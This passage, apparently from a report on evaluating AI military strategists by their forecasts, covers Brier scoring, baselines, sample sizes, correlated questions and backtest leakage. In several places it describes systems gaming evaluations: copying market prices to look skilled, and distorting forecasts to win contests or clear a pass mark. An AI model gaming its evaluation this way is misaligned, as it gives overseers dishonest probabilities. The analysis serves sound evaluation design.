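This strategist is good at telling dangerous crises from harmless ones but slightly overstates the danger. Overstatement is easier to fix than an inability to tell crises apart, because an evaluator with enough past outcomes can adjust the probabilities by formula. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that already makes this kind of adjustment. The paper reports that language models tend to hedge, for example by saying 60% when the true probability is 85%, so the system moves its final forecasts away from 50%. No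 such formula can separate a harmless crisis from a dangerous one if the strategist gives both the same probability.

Twenty forecasts are too few for firm conclusions about the parts. If one more of the 40% forecasts had come true, four-fifths of the calibration error would have disappeared. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the split is also harder to interpret when the questions cover different topics. A strategist could get a high discrimination figure just by giving high probabilities to ceasefire violations, which are common, and low probabilities to invasions, which are rare. The evaluator has to do the calculation for invasion questions alone to find out whether the strategist can tell one invasion threat from another.

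### Scoring forecasts that change

A strategist should revise its forecasts as news arrives, so a single question may have many answers to score. The usual method is to score the forecast that stands on each day and take an average, which can give some days more weight than others:

time-weighted score = Σ wₜ(pₜ − x)² / Σ wₜ

where pₜ is the forecast on day t, wₜ is that day's weight, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

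Schuler and colleagues recommend a weight of 1 for the first day, 2 for the second and so on, because forecasting generally gets easier as information accumulates, so late errors are harder to excuse. They also score a day without a forecast as if the forecaster had said 50%. Many tournament studies left such days out, so people could improve their scores by waiting until a question became easy.

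Suppose the adversary crosses a river on the last day of a ten-day question. One strategist says 30% for five days and then 90%, while another says 90% for five days and then 30%. With equal weights, both score 0.25. With rising weights, the first scores 0.14 and the second 0.36. Schuler and colleagues would attribute the second strategist's early success to luck, since it later abandoned the right answer. But its warning came while there was still time to reinforce the riverbank, and rising weights give little credit for that. If a strategist's job includes warning, separate scores for its forecasts 30 days, 14 days and two days before the deadline would be better.

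Averaging over days can also make a proper rule improper if a question closes as soon as the event happens. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found this fault in the scoring of two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. In its example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now and otherwise will not happen all year. If it happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it does not, those weeks are only two of the 52 in the average. For a forecast of p, the expected score is 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 74%. That forecast has an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for an honest 10%.

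Sempere and Lawsen note that a question about nuclear war, opened at the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis, could have had this fault. The evaluator can correct it by always averaging over the question's planned length and counting the days after an early close as zero error.

### Choosing what to compare the score with

If 5% of crises become wars, a strategist that knows nothing about any particular crisis can forecast 5% every time and score 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. That is much better than the 0.1375 in the example of the 20 crises, even though the strategist there could tell dangerous crises from safe ones. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

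An evaluator can fairly measure a strategist's edge, which is the average difference in Brier score between the strategist and a comparison forecast on the same questions. Here, a positive edge means the strategist did better.

The easiest comparison to produce is the base rate, meaning how often such events happen. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave language models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, without web search or market prices. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored 0.024 to 0.033 better than always stating the base rate, while a small Qwen model scored 0.018 worse. Only 34 of those later questions were about geopolitics, so the result is weak evidence about how well models forecast wars.

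A simple statistical model is harder to beat than the base rate. Suppose that a fifth of crises involve countries that have fought recently, and that 20% of those crises become wars, compared with 1.25% of the rest. The overall rate is still 5%, but a model that uses this one fact scores 0.0419. A strategist that scores 0.0400 has an edge of 0.0075 over the base rate but only 0.0019 over the model, so the simple model could have achieved three-quarters of the strategist's apparent skill.

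Comparing the strategist with a human panel shows whether it improves on the people it would advise or replace, but the result depends on how the evaluator runs the panel. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the general public's median answer scored 0.145 and its mean answer scored 0.159, according to Alur and colleagues. Using the mean instead of the median could therefore add 0.014 to a system's lead over the panel.

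Panels also go out of date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared current systems with superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledged that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for the fall. Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone and had barely updated their forecasts. A military evaluator could avoid both problems by having a team of staff analysts answer the strategist's questions on the same day, with the same intelligence, and revise their answers whenever the strategist does.

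A market price combines the judgments of many people with money at stake, so it is often the hardest comparison to beat. But many military questions have no market, and the price in a market with few traders may be a poor forecast.

The same system can look excellent or ordinary depending on what it is compared with. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.0753 on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets.

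| Comparison forecast | Its Brier score | The system's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.2500 | +0.175 |
| General public (median) | 0.1035 | +0.028 |
| Market price | 0.0965 | +0.021 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.0740 | −0.001 |

On a harder set built from 322 actively traded markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106, so the system did worse by 0.015. In the table, the system beat the market price, but it had seen that price. Without it, the system scored 0.085, and its edge fell by about half.

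### The copying problem

A strategist that sees an accurate market price can repeat it and appear skilled. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost perfectly correlated with the market prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Following the price this closely was enough to put it ahead of every other language model, including newer ones, on ForecastBench's market questions. Alur and colleagues calculate that the best language model in ForecastBench's original study, which scored 0.109 on these questions, would have done better by repeating the price.

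Writing in *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked how common this is. As of 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems, with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it.

The test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. The price in the prompts was ten days older and somewhat less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077), so the test disadvantaged any system that could not look up the newer one. Even against the price in the prompts, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than a system that copied it.

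The conclusion that none demonstrably beat the market allows for the number of tests, because among hundreds of forecasters, a few will seem to beat it by luck. A system from the company Cassi AI came close, with an edge of 0.022, as did the superforecasters, with an edge of 0.017. Dominus argues that these two deserve more attention than a pair that stood out by luck among 527, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions, and they had seen the prices too.

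ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without showing them the price. Converted from the Brier Index, their typical score is about 0.235 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, it is about 0.102, worse than the 0.085 they would have scored by repeating the price unchanged.

The obvious remedy is to hide the market price from the strategist. ForecastBench keeps a separate leaderboard for models that receive no prices and have no tools. Hiding the price is harder when a system can search the web. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market sites, but the odds can still appear in news articles. An evaluator who controls everything the strategist reads, as on a closed military network, could hide the price more thoroughly.

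Another remedy is to subtract the strategist's squared error from that of the market price. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calls the result the Alpha Score. If the market says 60%, the strategist says 80% and the event happens, the strategist scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event does not happen, it scores 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. A strategist that copies the market price always scores zero. The score is still proper because the strategist has no control over the market's error.

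Subtracting the market's score makes copying visible but doesn't change the ranking. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, shows that if everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount. A strategist that copies the market has an edge of zero and still ranks above an independent one with an edge of −0.025, even if the independent one is more useful. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 80% and 40%, for a Brier score of 0.20, and the independent strategist gave them 40% and 70%, for 0.225. Averaging the two forecasts gives 60% and 55%, which scores 0.18, better than either alone. The independent strategist had information that the market price lacked, whereas averaging a copier's forecasts with the market's would have changed nothing.

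Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much each forecaster adds to the price in this sense. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the leading language models added almost nothing, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added far more, but only one round of human data was available. Alur and colleagues got a better result with their system, which has much stronger search. On the harder set of markets, combining its forecasts with the market price beat using the price alone. An evaluator can run the same check on a strategist by collecting its forecasts with the price hidden and testing whether combining them with the price is more accurate than the price alone.

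Copying helps even more when the strategist is compared with the average score of the other forecasters. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a copier forecasts their average, 40%. If the event happens, their scores average 0.40 and the copier gets 0.36. If it does not, their scores average 0.20 and the copier gets 0.16. The copier's score is lower, and so better, in both cases. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who copies the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. The evaluator should therefore compare the strategist with the panel's combined forecast, because a copier can only tie it.

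### How contests and pass marks spoil honesty

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. A forecaster that wants to come first may do better by exaggerating. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it gives itself a 20% chance of winning. If it says 95% instead, it gives itself an 80% chance, because it now wins if the event happens.

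The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games did something similar. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Forecasters who are ahead have the opposite temptation. MacKay was leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games left. To protect his lead, he switched to much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been copying all along.

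A pass mark can cause both distortions. Suppose an army will accept a strategist only if its average squared error over 20 questions is 0.20 or less, which allows a total of 4.00. If the total is 3.96 after 19 questions, the error on the last one can be at most 0.04. If the strategist believes the event has a 60% chance, an honest answer fails whatever happens, but saying 80% gives it a 60% chance of passing. If the total is instead 3.75, saying 50% guarantees a pass, so the strategist has a reason to say 50% even if it is 90% sure that an attack is coming.

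If an army buys only the top-ranked system, developers have a reason to submit the version most likely to come first, which may be an overconfident one. This is true even if the AI strategist itself isn't trying to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. They propose holding a lottery on each question, with better odds for better forecasts, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over many questions, this almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning about one event gives no information about the others, which is rarely true of events in the same war.

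An army is unlikely to choose a strategist by lottery. It could instead raise developers' pay in proportion to improvements in their systems' Brier scores, which keeps the incentive to forecast honestly. If it must pick one winner, it should use many questions and keep the running scores secret. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations of a five-question tournament with 30 rivals, a perfect forecaster raised its chance of a top-three finish from about 13% to 17% by distorting two answers. Beyond about ten questions, distorting any one answer helped much less.

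The strategist should also have to answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen its average by answering any question where the true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if it knows that probability exactly. A strategist that could choose its questions would skip the uncertain crises, where a commander most needs its advice.

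## How much faster a forecast record grows than a campaign record

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether an AI strategist wins more than half its campaigns against equally strong opponents. An ordinary strategist would win 50%, and a good one might win 60%. The evaluator needs a pass mark that an ordinary strategist would reach by luck only 5% of the time, and enough campaigns for a good one to reach it 80% of the time.

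Over n campaigns, the share of wins varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Luck carries an ordinary strategist more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average only 5% of the time. The good strategist will do better than 0.842 standard deviations below its own average 80% of the time. The difference between 50% and 60% has to be large enough for both margins:

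0.6 − 0.5 = 1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4/n)

Solving this gives n = 153 campaigns, of which the strategist would have to win 87. A strategist that wins 80% of the time is much easier to recognize and needs only about 15 campaigns. (The formula is a little generous with numbers this small. An exact count gives 18.)

Comparing two strategists takes even longer. If one wins 60% of its campaigns and the other 50%, and the evaluator knows neither rate in advance, each needs a record of about 305 campaigns. The two strategists would also have fought different enemies, so the one with the better record might have faced weaker opponents.

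Min's data on battles cover 97 wars between states over 181 years. At that rate, even a strategist that advised one side in every such war, with one campaign per war, would need 28 years to complete 15 campaigns and 285 years to complete 153.

### How many independent forecasts it takes

When two strategists forecast the same events, the evaluator can compare them question by question, which removes much of the luck. Campaign records don't allow this comparison because two strategists cannot fight the same campaign.

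Call the strategist's forecast p, the comparison forecast b and the outcome x, coded 1 or 0 as before. The difference between their Brier scores is

d = (b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)x.

Both forecasts are fixed before the event, so only x is left to chance. If the event's true probability is q, the variance of x is q(1 − q). Multiplying x by 2(b − p) multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so the variance of d is

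4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

If the two forecasts are close together, there is little luck in the difference between their scores. If they are identical, there is none.

Suppose the comparison forecast for an attack is 50% and the strategist says 65%. The strategist gains 0.1275 if the attack comes and loses 0.1725 if it does not. If the true probability is 50%, the standard deviation of this gain or loss is 0.15, the same as the gap between the forecasts. That is large compared with good forecasters' edges, which are often 0.02 or less.

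Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this variance to calculate how many independent questions an evaluator needs, with the same 5% and 80% standards as before:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / edge)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

They assume a typical gap of 0.15 and events with a true probability near 50%, so the formula reduces to about 0.139 divided by the square of the edge.

| True edge | Independent forecasts needed |
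|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of forecasts, but the top row is too optimistic. If the strategist's probabilities are correct, its expected edge on a question is exactly (b − p)², so a gap of 0.15 produces an edge of only 0.0225. An edge of 0.05 would normally require gaps of about 0.22, and the formula then gives 124 forecasts.

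Skill at forecasting rare events takes longer to detect than one would expect from the table. Suppose the comparison forecast gives each of many possible invasions a 1% chance, and the strategist correctly gives each a 5% chance. The strategist's edge is only 0.0016 per question, so the evaluator would need roughly 730 questions to detect it, and about 37 of the invasions would have to happen.

MacKay offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether a lead is due to luck. If two forecasters typically differ by δ, the difference between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For forecasters who differ by 0.1, that is at most 0.01 over 100 questions, so a lead of more than 0.02 is probably due to skill. His own World Cup lead was 0.002 after 64 matches, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky. He also calculates that when events are close to coin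 tosses, someone whose forecasts are always ten percentage points off the true probabilities has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400.

A short record can also hide real skill. With gaps of 0.15 and a true edge of 0.02, a strategist would pass a 100-question test only 38% of the time. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov with about 350 forecasts per agent, three agents had real information about the events and scored 0.003 to 0.005 better than the market, but none of the leads was statistically significant. An agent that guessed at random was easy to detect.

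Real tournaments show the same pattern. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* describes a 2024 contest in which 113 shared questions were enough to show that a team of professional forecasters was ahead of the best AI systems. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the two groups again on 99 questions. The AI team trailed by 1.25 points on the platform's scale, but the 95% interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so the evaluators could not tell which team was better. If the true difference is 1.25 points and scores vary as much as they did in 2026, detecting it would take about 1,300 shared questions.

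### Why fifty questions about one war are worth far fewer

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same war are not. If an adversary decides to escalate, it may mobilize reservists, close its airspace and expel diplomats, and a strategist that expected escalation will be right about all three.

The formula for d implies that if the strategist gives a higher probability than the comparison forecast on two questions, its score differences on them have the same correlation as the outcomes. If it is higher on one and lower on the other, the correlation changes sign, and good luck on one question tends to offset bad luck on the other. A strategist that gives higher probabilities than the comparison to every bad outcome in a war is therefore making something close to one large bet. It may also forecast some wars better than others, which makes its results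 within each war more alike.

If there are m questions about a conflict, and any two of their score differences have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. The effective number of forecasts, meaning the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information, is therefore

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

As m grows, the effective number of independent questions approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty questions about a war are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 9.9.

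The table shows what this does to the 348 forecasts needed to detect an edge of 0.02.

| Assumed correlation ρ | Questions needed, at 50 per conflict | Conflicts needed, at 50 questions each | Fewest conflicts possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 348 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.02 | about 690 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.1 | about 2,050 | 42 | 35 |
| 0.3 | about 5,460 | 110 | 105 |

The last column gives the minimum number of conflicts needed, however many questions the evaluator writes. For an edge of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1, the minimum is 140 conflicts, close to the 153 campaigns needed to recognize a strategist who wins 60% of the time. The forecaster still has one large advantage because it can be scored on other people's conflicts.

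Covering more conflicts also reduces the number of questions needed. With a correlation of 0.1 and ten questions per conflict, the evaluator would need about 660 questions over 67 conflicts, a third as many questions as with fifty per conflict.

These correlations are assumptions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also uses 0.1, but only as an illustration, when it applies this correction to safety tests whose prompts share templates. No one appears to have published a measured correlation for score differences between forecasters on questions about the same war.

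The nearest measurements come from other AI tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between a model's results on variants of the same math problem. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates made the average score more than three times as variable. The typical correlation between programming tasks from the same code repository was much lower, about 0.035. For an edge of 0.02, a correlation of 0.74 would require at least 258 conflicts, while a correlation of 0.035 would require at least 13.

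Qiu measured whether models succeeded, not the difference between two models' scores. Two forecasters who answer the same questions will both do worse on the hard ones, so some of the similarity should cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. When Qiu allowed for the difficulty of the programming tasks, the correlation fell from 0.034 to 0.012. This is a reason to hope for a low correlation in war forecasts. But wars, unlike code repositories, have a few leaders whose decisions can settle dozens of questions at once.

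An evaluator could estimate the correlation from the strategist's own record by checking whether its average edge varies more from war to war than chance would explain. This fails if the record covers only a few wars. Qiu tried a method of this kind on 40 programming tasks from two repositories, and its "95%" intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and never when the tasks came from one repository. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard error bars are unreliable for small sets of related questions, and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better.

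Qiu solves this by using results from ten earlier programming systems to predict how much more a typical new system's score would vary because the tasks were grouped. The predictions were usually accurate to within a few percent. A military evaluator could do the same by having several forecasters answer all the questions, although the prediction might be less accurate for a strategist with unusual views.

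Some evaluators use simpler rules. Prophet Arena, a test of AI forecasters described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), gives every event the same total weight however many questions it has. This stops large events from dominating the average, but it gives no credit for the extra information in a second question. Metaculus proposed a compromise in 2024 for groups of logically related questions. Each question in a group of N gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so a group of three counts as 1.5 questions, a group of six as 2.4 and a group of 64 as about six. If a question is repeated, the second asking counts as a half, the third as a third, and so on, so asking every week for six months whether a besieged city will fall would count as about four questions.

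Metaculus chose these weights by judgment rather than by measuring correlations. The weights had a large effect on the rankings. One AI system moved from 13th place to 6th, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as only 1.5 forecasts after weighting. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

The outcomes of separate wars can also share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a system that forecasts 2025 political and economic events in September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election that November. Many answers about wars that rely on American weapons depend on it too.

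In an extreme case, 100 questions might all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. Honest forecasts of 50% would score 0.25. A strategist that gambles on one side, giving 90% to every outcome that would follow from its victory, scores 0.01 if that side wins and 0.81 if it loses. If several strategists in a contest gamble, one that guessed correctly will probably come first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new outcomes, so that any one election affects only one period.

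### From questions to years

Forecasting questions on general topics are plentiful, and Li and colleagues drew their test of language models from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. But a forecast record about war grows more slowly because it needs many separate conflicts and the evaluator has to wait for each outcome.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a new system typically enters ForecastBench's preliminary ranking about ten days after it submits its forecasts, once at least 225 of its questions from data series have been settled. It enters the main ranking after 50 days. Those 225 questions would be enough to detect an edge of 0.025 if they were independent and the gaps were about 0.15. They are probably not independent, because ForecastBench generates them from templates. In the question set examined by *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 3,220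 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED's conflict data.

Human-written questions used to arrive much more slowly. The US intelligence community's tournament posed about 100 to 150 a year from 2011, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014). At that rate, 348 questions would take 2.3 to 3.5 years, even if they were all independent. Only 23 of the 123 events that the superforecasters were asked about in the second year happened. Outcomes vary less when most of the answers are no, so luck matters less. That would cut the requirement to about 210 questions if the gaps between forecasts stayed at 0.15, but in practice the gaps would probably shrink too, which would raise it again.

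The time needed to test a strategist depends mostly on which conflicts count. Rustad's count of 65 active conflicts in 2025 includes many civil wars. Asking one question a month about each conflict would produce 715 questions in 11 months. With a correlation of 0.1 between questions on the same conflict, these would be equivalent to about 357 independent questions, just enough to detect an edge of 0.02. If each question resolves a month after it is asked, the whole test takes about a year.

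An evaluator who cares only about crises between states has far fewer conflicts to work with. The International Crisis Behavior Project lists about five new crises a year, so accumulating 42 would take more than eight years.

| Record | What the evaluator wants to detect | Source of results | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 80% winner | One campaign in every war between states | 28 years |
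| Campaigns | 60% winner | One campaign in every war between states | 285 years |
| Forecasts | Edge of 0.02 | One question a month on each of 65 conflicts | About 1 year |
| Forecasts | Edge of 0.02 | 50 questions on each new international crisis | About 8 years |
| Forecasts | Edge of 0.01 | 50 questions on each new international crisis | About 33 years |

*The forecast rows assume a correlation of 0.1 and gaps of 0.15.*

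If the questions cover all 65 conflicts, the forecast record grows 28 to 285 times as fast as the campaign record. If they cover only international crises, it grows 3 to 34 times as fast for an edge of 0.02. For an edge of 0.01, it ranges from slightly slower to about nine times as fast. These figures compare only waiting times, because nobody knows what forecasting edge would correspond to winning 60% of campaigns.

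The comparison overstates how fast a campaign record grows, because no strategist will take part in every war. An army that fights one campaign a decade would wait 150 years for 15 results. Even the slowest forecast record in the table grows more than four times as fast as that.

The size of the edge matters most, because halving it quadruples the time needed. Next is the correlation between forecasts about the same conflict, which can make an edge impossible to detect. With a correlation of 0.1, forecasts about the 65 active conflicts could never provide more information than 650 independent forecasts, so no number of questions about them would reveal an edge of 0.01. The evaluator would have to wait for new wars, or for the old ones to change so much that they were effectively new. Long horizons add a fixed delay. Asking about events a year away instead of a month away would nearly double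 the length of the one-year test but add little to the eight-year one.

### Checking the record before it is finished

An army collecting forecasts for years will probably check the scores along the way. If it stops as soon as the strategist appears to be better, each check is another chance for the strategist to pass by luck.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated the effect of checking for a winner early, using two equally good forecasters and 600 questions. An ordinary test at the 5% level should result in a false winner 5% of the time. When they also tested after 150, 300 and 450 questions, and stopped at the first significant result, the rate was 12%. The highest rate across their simulations was 15%.

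The proposed method works like a running bet against the claim that the strategist is no better than the comparison forecast. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Suppose the comparison forecast for an attack is 40% and the strategist says 60%. The strategist has the better expected Brier score only if the true probability is above 50%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The evaluator therefore bets on a slightly higher probability, such as 55%, and multiplies the stake by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 if the attack happens or by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 if it does not.

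If the true probability is 50% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20. An evaluator can therefore check the stake after every question and declare the strategist better as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of declaring this when the strategist is not better.

This freedom slows the test somewhat. If 60% is the right probability for every question the strategist gives it to, the stake, growing at its typical rate, reaches 20 after about 200 such questions. A test with a fixed length would need about 150.

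A strategist can also pass this test without being the better forecaster overall. Henzi and Ziegel test the claim that the comparison forecast is at least as good on every question, so the strategist can disprove it by being better only some of the time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A powerful test would eventually reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, and an army that misread the result would adopt the worse of the two.

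Choe and Ramdas instead test which forecaster is better on average. After each question, they calculate a range for the average score difference, with a 95% chance that every one of these ranges contains the true average difference up to that point. The army can stop the comparison when the whole range is above zero. They compared Las Vegas betting odds with forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, or four seasons. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops a similar test for calibration, which an evaluator can use to watch for a strategist that is becoming overconfident.

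None of these methods turns fifty questions about one war into fifty independent ones. They are simplest to use when each outcome is known before the next forecast is due, but a strategist may have dozens of questions open at once. Henzi and Ziegel handle overlapping forecasts by splitting them into separate sequences and averaging the stakes, which weakens the test. An evaluator could instead average all the questions open together on one conflict and treat the result as a single observation. This avoids counting related questions as independent evidence, but the record grows slowly and the evaluator again needs many conflicts.

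### When a new version replaces the old one

A forecast record that takes eight years to build will outlast the system that started it. Developers replace language models far more often than every eight years, and they change the instructions, search tools and methods of combining answers around them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between January and July 2026, Cassi AI refined how its system gathers and organizes information. A single running score for a system like this mixes the results of several different versions.

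A newer version is not necessarily a better forecaster. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave 65 of its own AI systems the same prompt to compare their underlying models. At a high reasoning setting, the system using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and the one using the later GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6. The 95% intervals overlapped heavily, so even after nearly 300 questions each, the newer model could have been better or worse.

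Other changes are too large to ignore. The Metaculus AI team trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus picks the best systems each time, so the teams had different members, but an army that relied on the 2025 result would have badly underrated the systems available a year later.

How much of the old record should count depends on how much the edge tends to change between versions. If it typically changes by τ, and the score difference on one question has a standard deviation of σ, an old record of n independent forecasts is worth

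σ² / (σ²/n + τ²)

forecasts by the new version. This can never exceed σ²/τ². With a σ of 0.15 and a typical change of 0.01, a record of 1,000 forecasts is worth about 184 new ones, and even an endless record is worth only 225. The 0.01 is an assumption, and an evaluator would have to watch several replacements to estimate it.

Running both versions on the same open questions is a better way to check whether the new one is worse. Their forecasts will often be similar, and the closer they are, the less luck affects the difference in scores. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.05 and the versions are equally good, about 155 independent questions would be enough to rule out a loss of 0.01, compared with 1,392 for forecasters that differ by 0.15. The army would have to keep the old version running until those questions were settled.

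## Getting scores without waiting for real events

An army that needs a strategist this year cannot wait eight years for enough new crises. An evaluator can get scores sooner from past wars, simulated wars, contradictions among the strategist's forecasts, or expert judgment. Each method substitutes something for a real future outcome, so its scores are only as reliable as that substitute.

### Testing a strategist on past wars

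In a backtest, the evaluator picks a past date, tries to limit the strategist to information from before that date, and asks about later events whose outcomes are already known. FutureSearch, a company that develops forecasting systems, runs a backtest with 1,907 resolved questions. For each question, the forecasting system can search tens of thousands of saved web pages, all collected before the question resolved.

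Large sets like this can reveal small differences in skill. Liptay and colleagues report that their 1,417 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. By the formula used earlier, a difference that small is detectable for events near 50% only if the two forecasters' answers typically differ by about six percentage points.

An evaluator could also use backtesting to address the shortage of conflicts by asking about hundreds of past crises in an afternoon, but the strategist may already know how they ended.

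The choice of questions alone can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early like this, and that in another set at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. An evaluator can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

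Questions written from old news articles have a similar fault. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. A question about whether a drone will hit a particular grain warehouse on a particular Tuesday would have the same problem.

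Search results leak outcomes too. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines beside old articles. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January–September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even when pages are dated correctly, their order can hint at later events because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began.

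In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude that date filters are not enough to prevent leaks and recommend saved web pages with reliable timestamps. FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question at the time of the forecast. This prevents leaks through search, but it doesn't change what the language model learned in training.

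### What the model remembers

A partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a strategist's score. Suppose that without that memory it would have given an invasion a 20% chance, and the invasion happened. Its Brier score would be 0.64. If something in its training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. In general, leaked information that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)².

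Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use this model to conclude that leakage distorts backtests most for events that surprised people at the time and that the training data covered heavily. A surprise invasion fits both descriptions, so a backtest may exaggerate a strategist's skill most on the questions where a commander most needs warning.

Evaluators usually look for such leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data are supposed to end. They take better scores before the cutoff as a sign of memory. But a model also has a legitimate advantage on events close to its cutoff, because its knowledge of the situation is fresher. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did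 significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score. Zhang and Stadie also prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate memory from fresher knowledge, however many questions the evaluator asks.

A second model can help estimate leakage. Suppose the strategist's Brier score is 0.05 worse on events after its cutoff than on events before it. Suppose also that an older model from the same family, with a cutoff before all of these events, scores 0.03 worse on the later ones. If fresher knowledge helps both models equally, the remaining 0.02 is leakage. If the older model is too weak to benefit from fresher knowledge, this method overstates the leakage.

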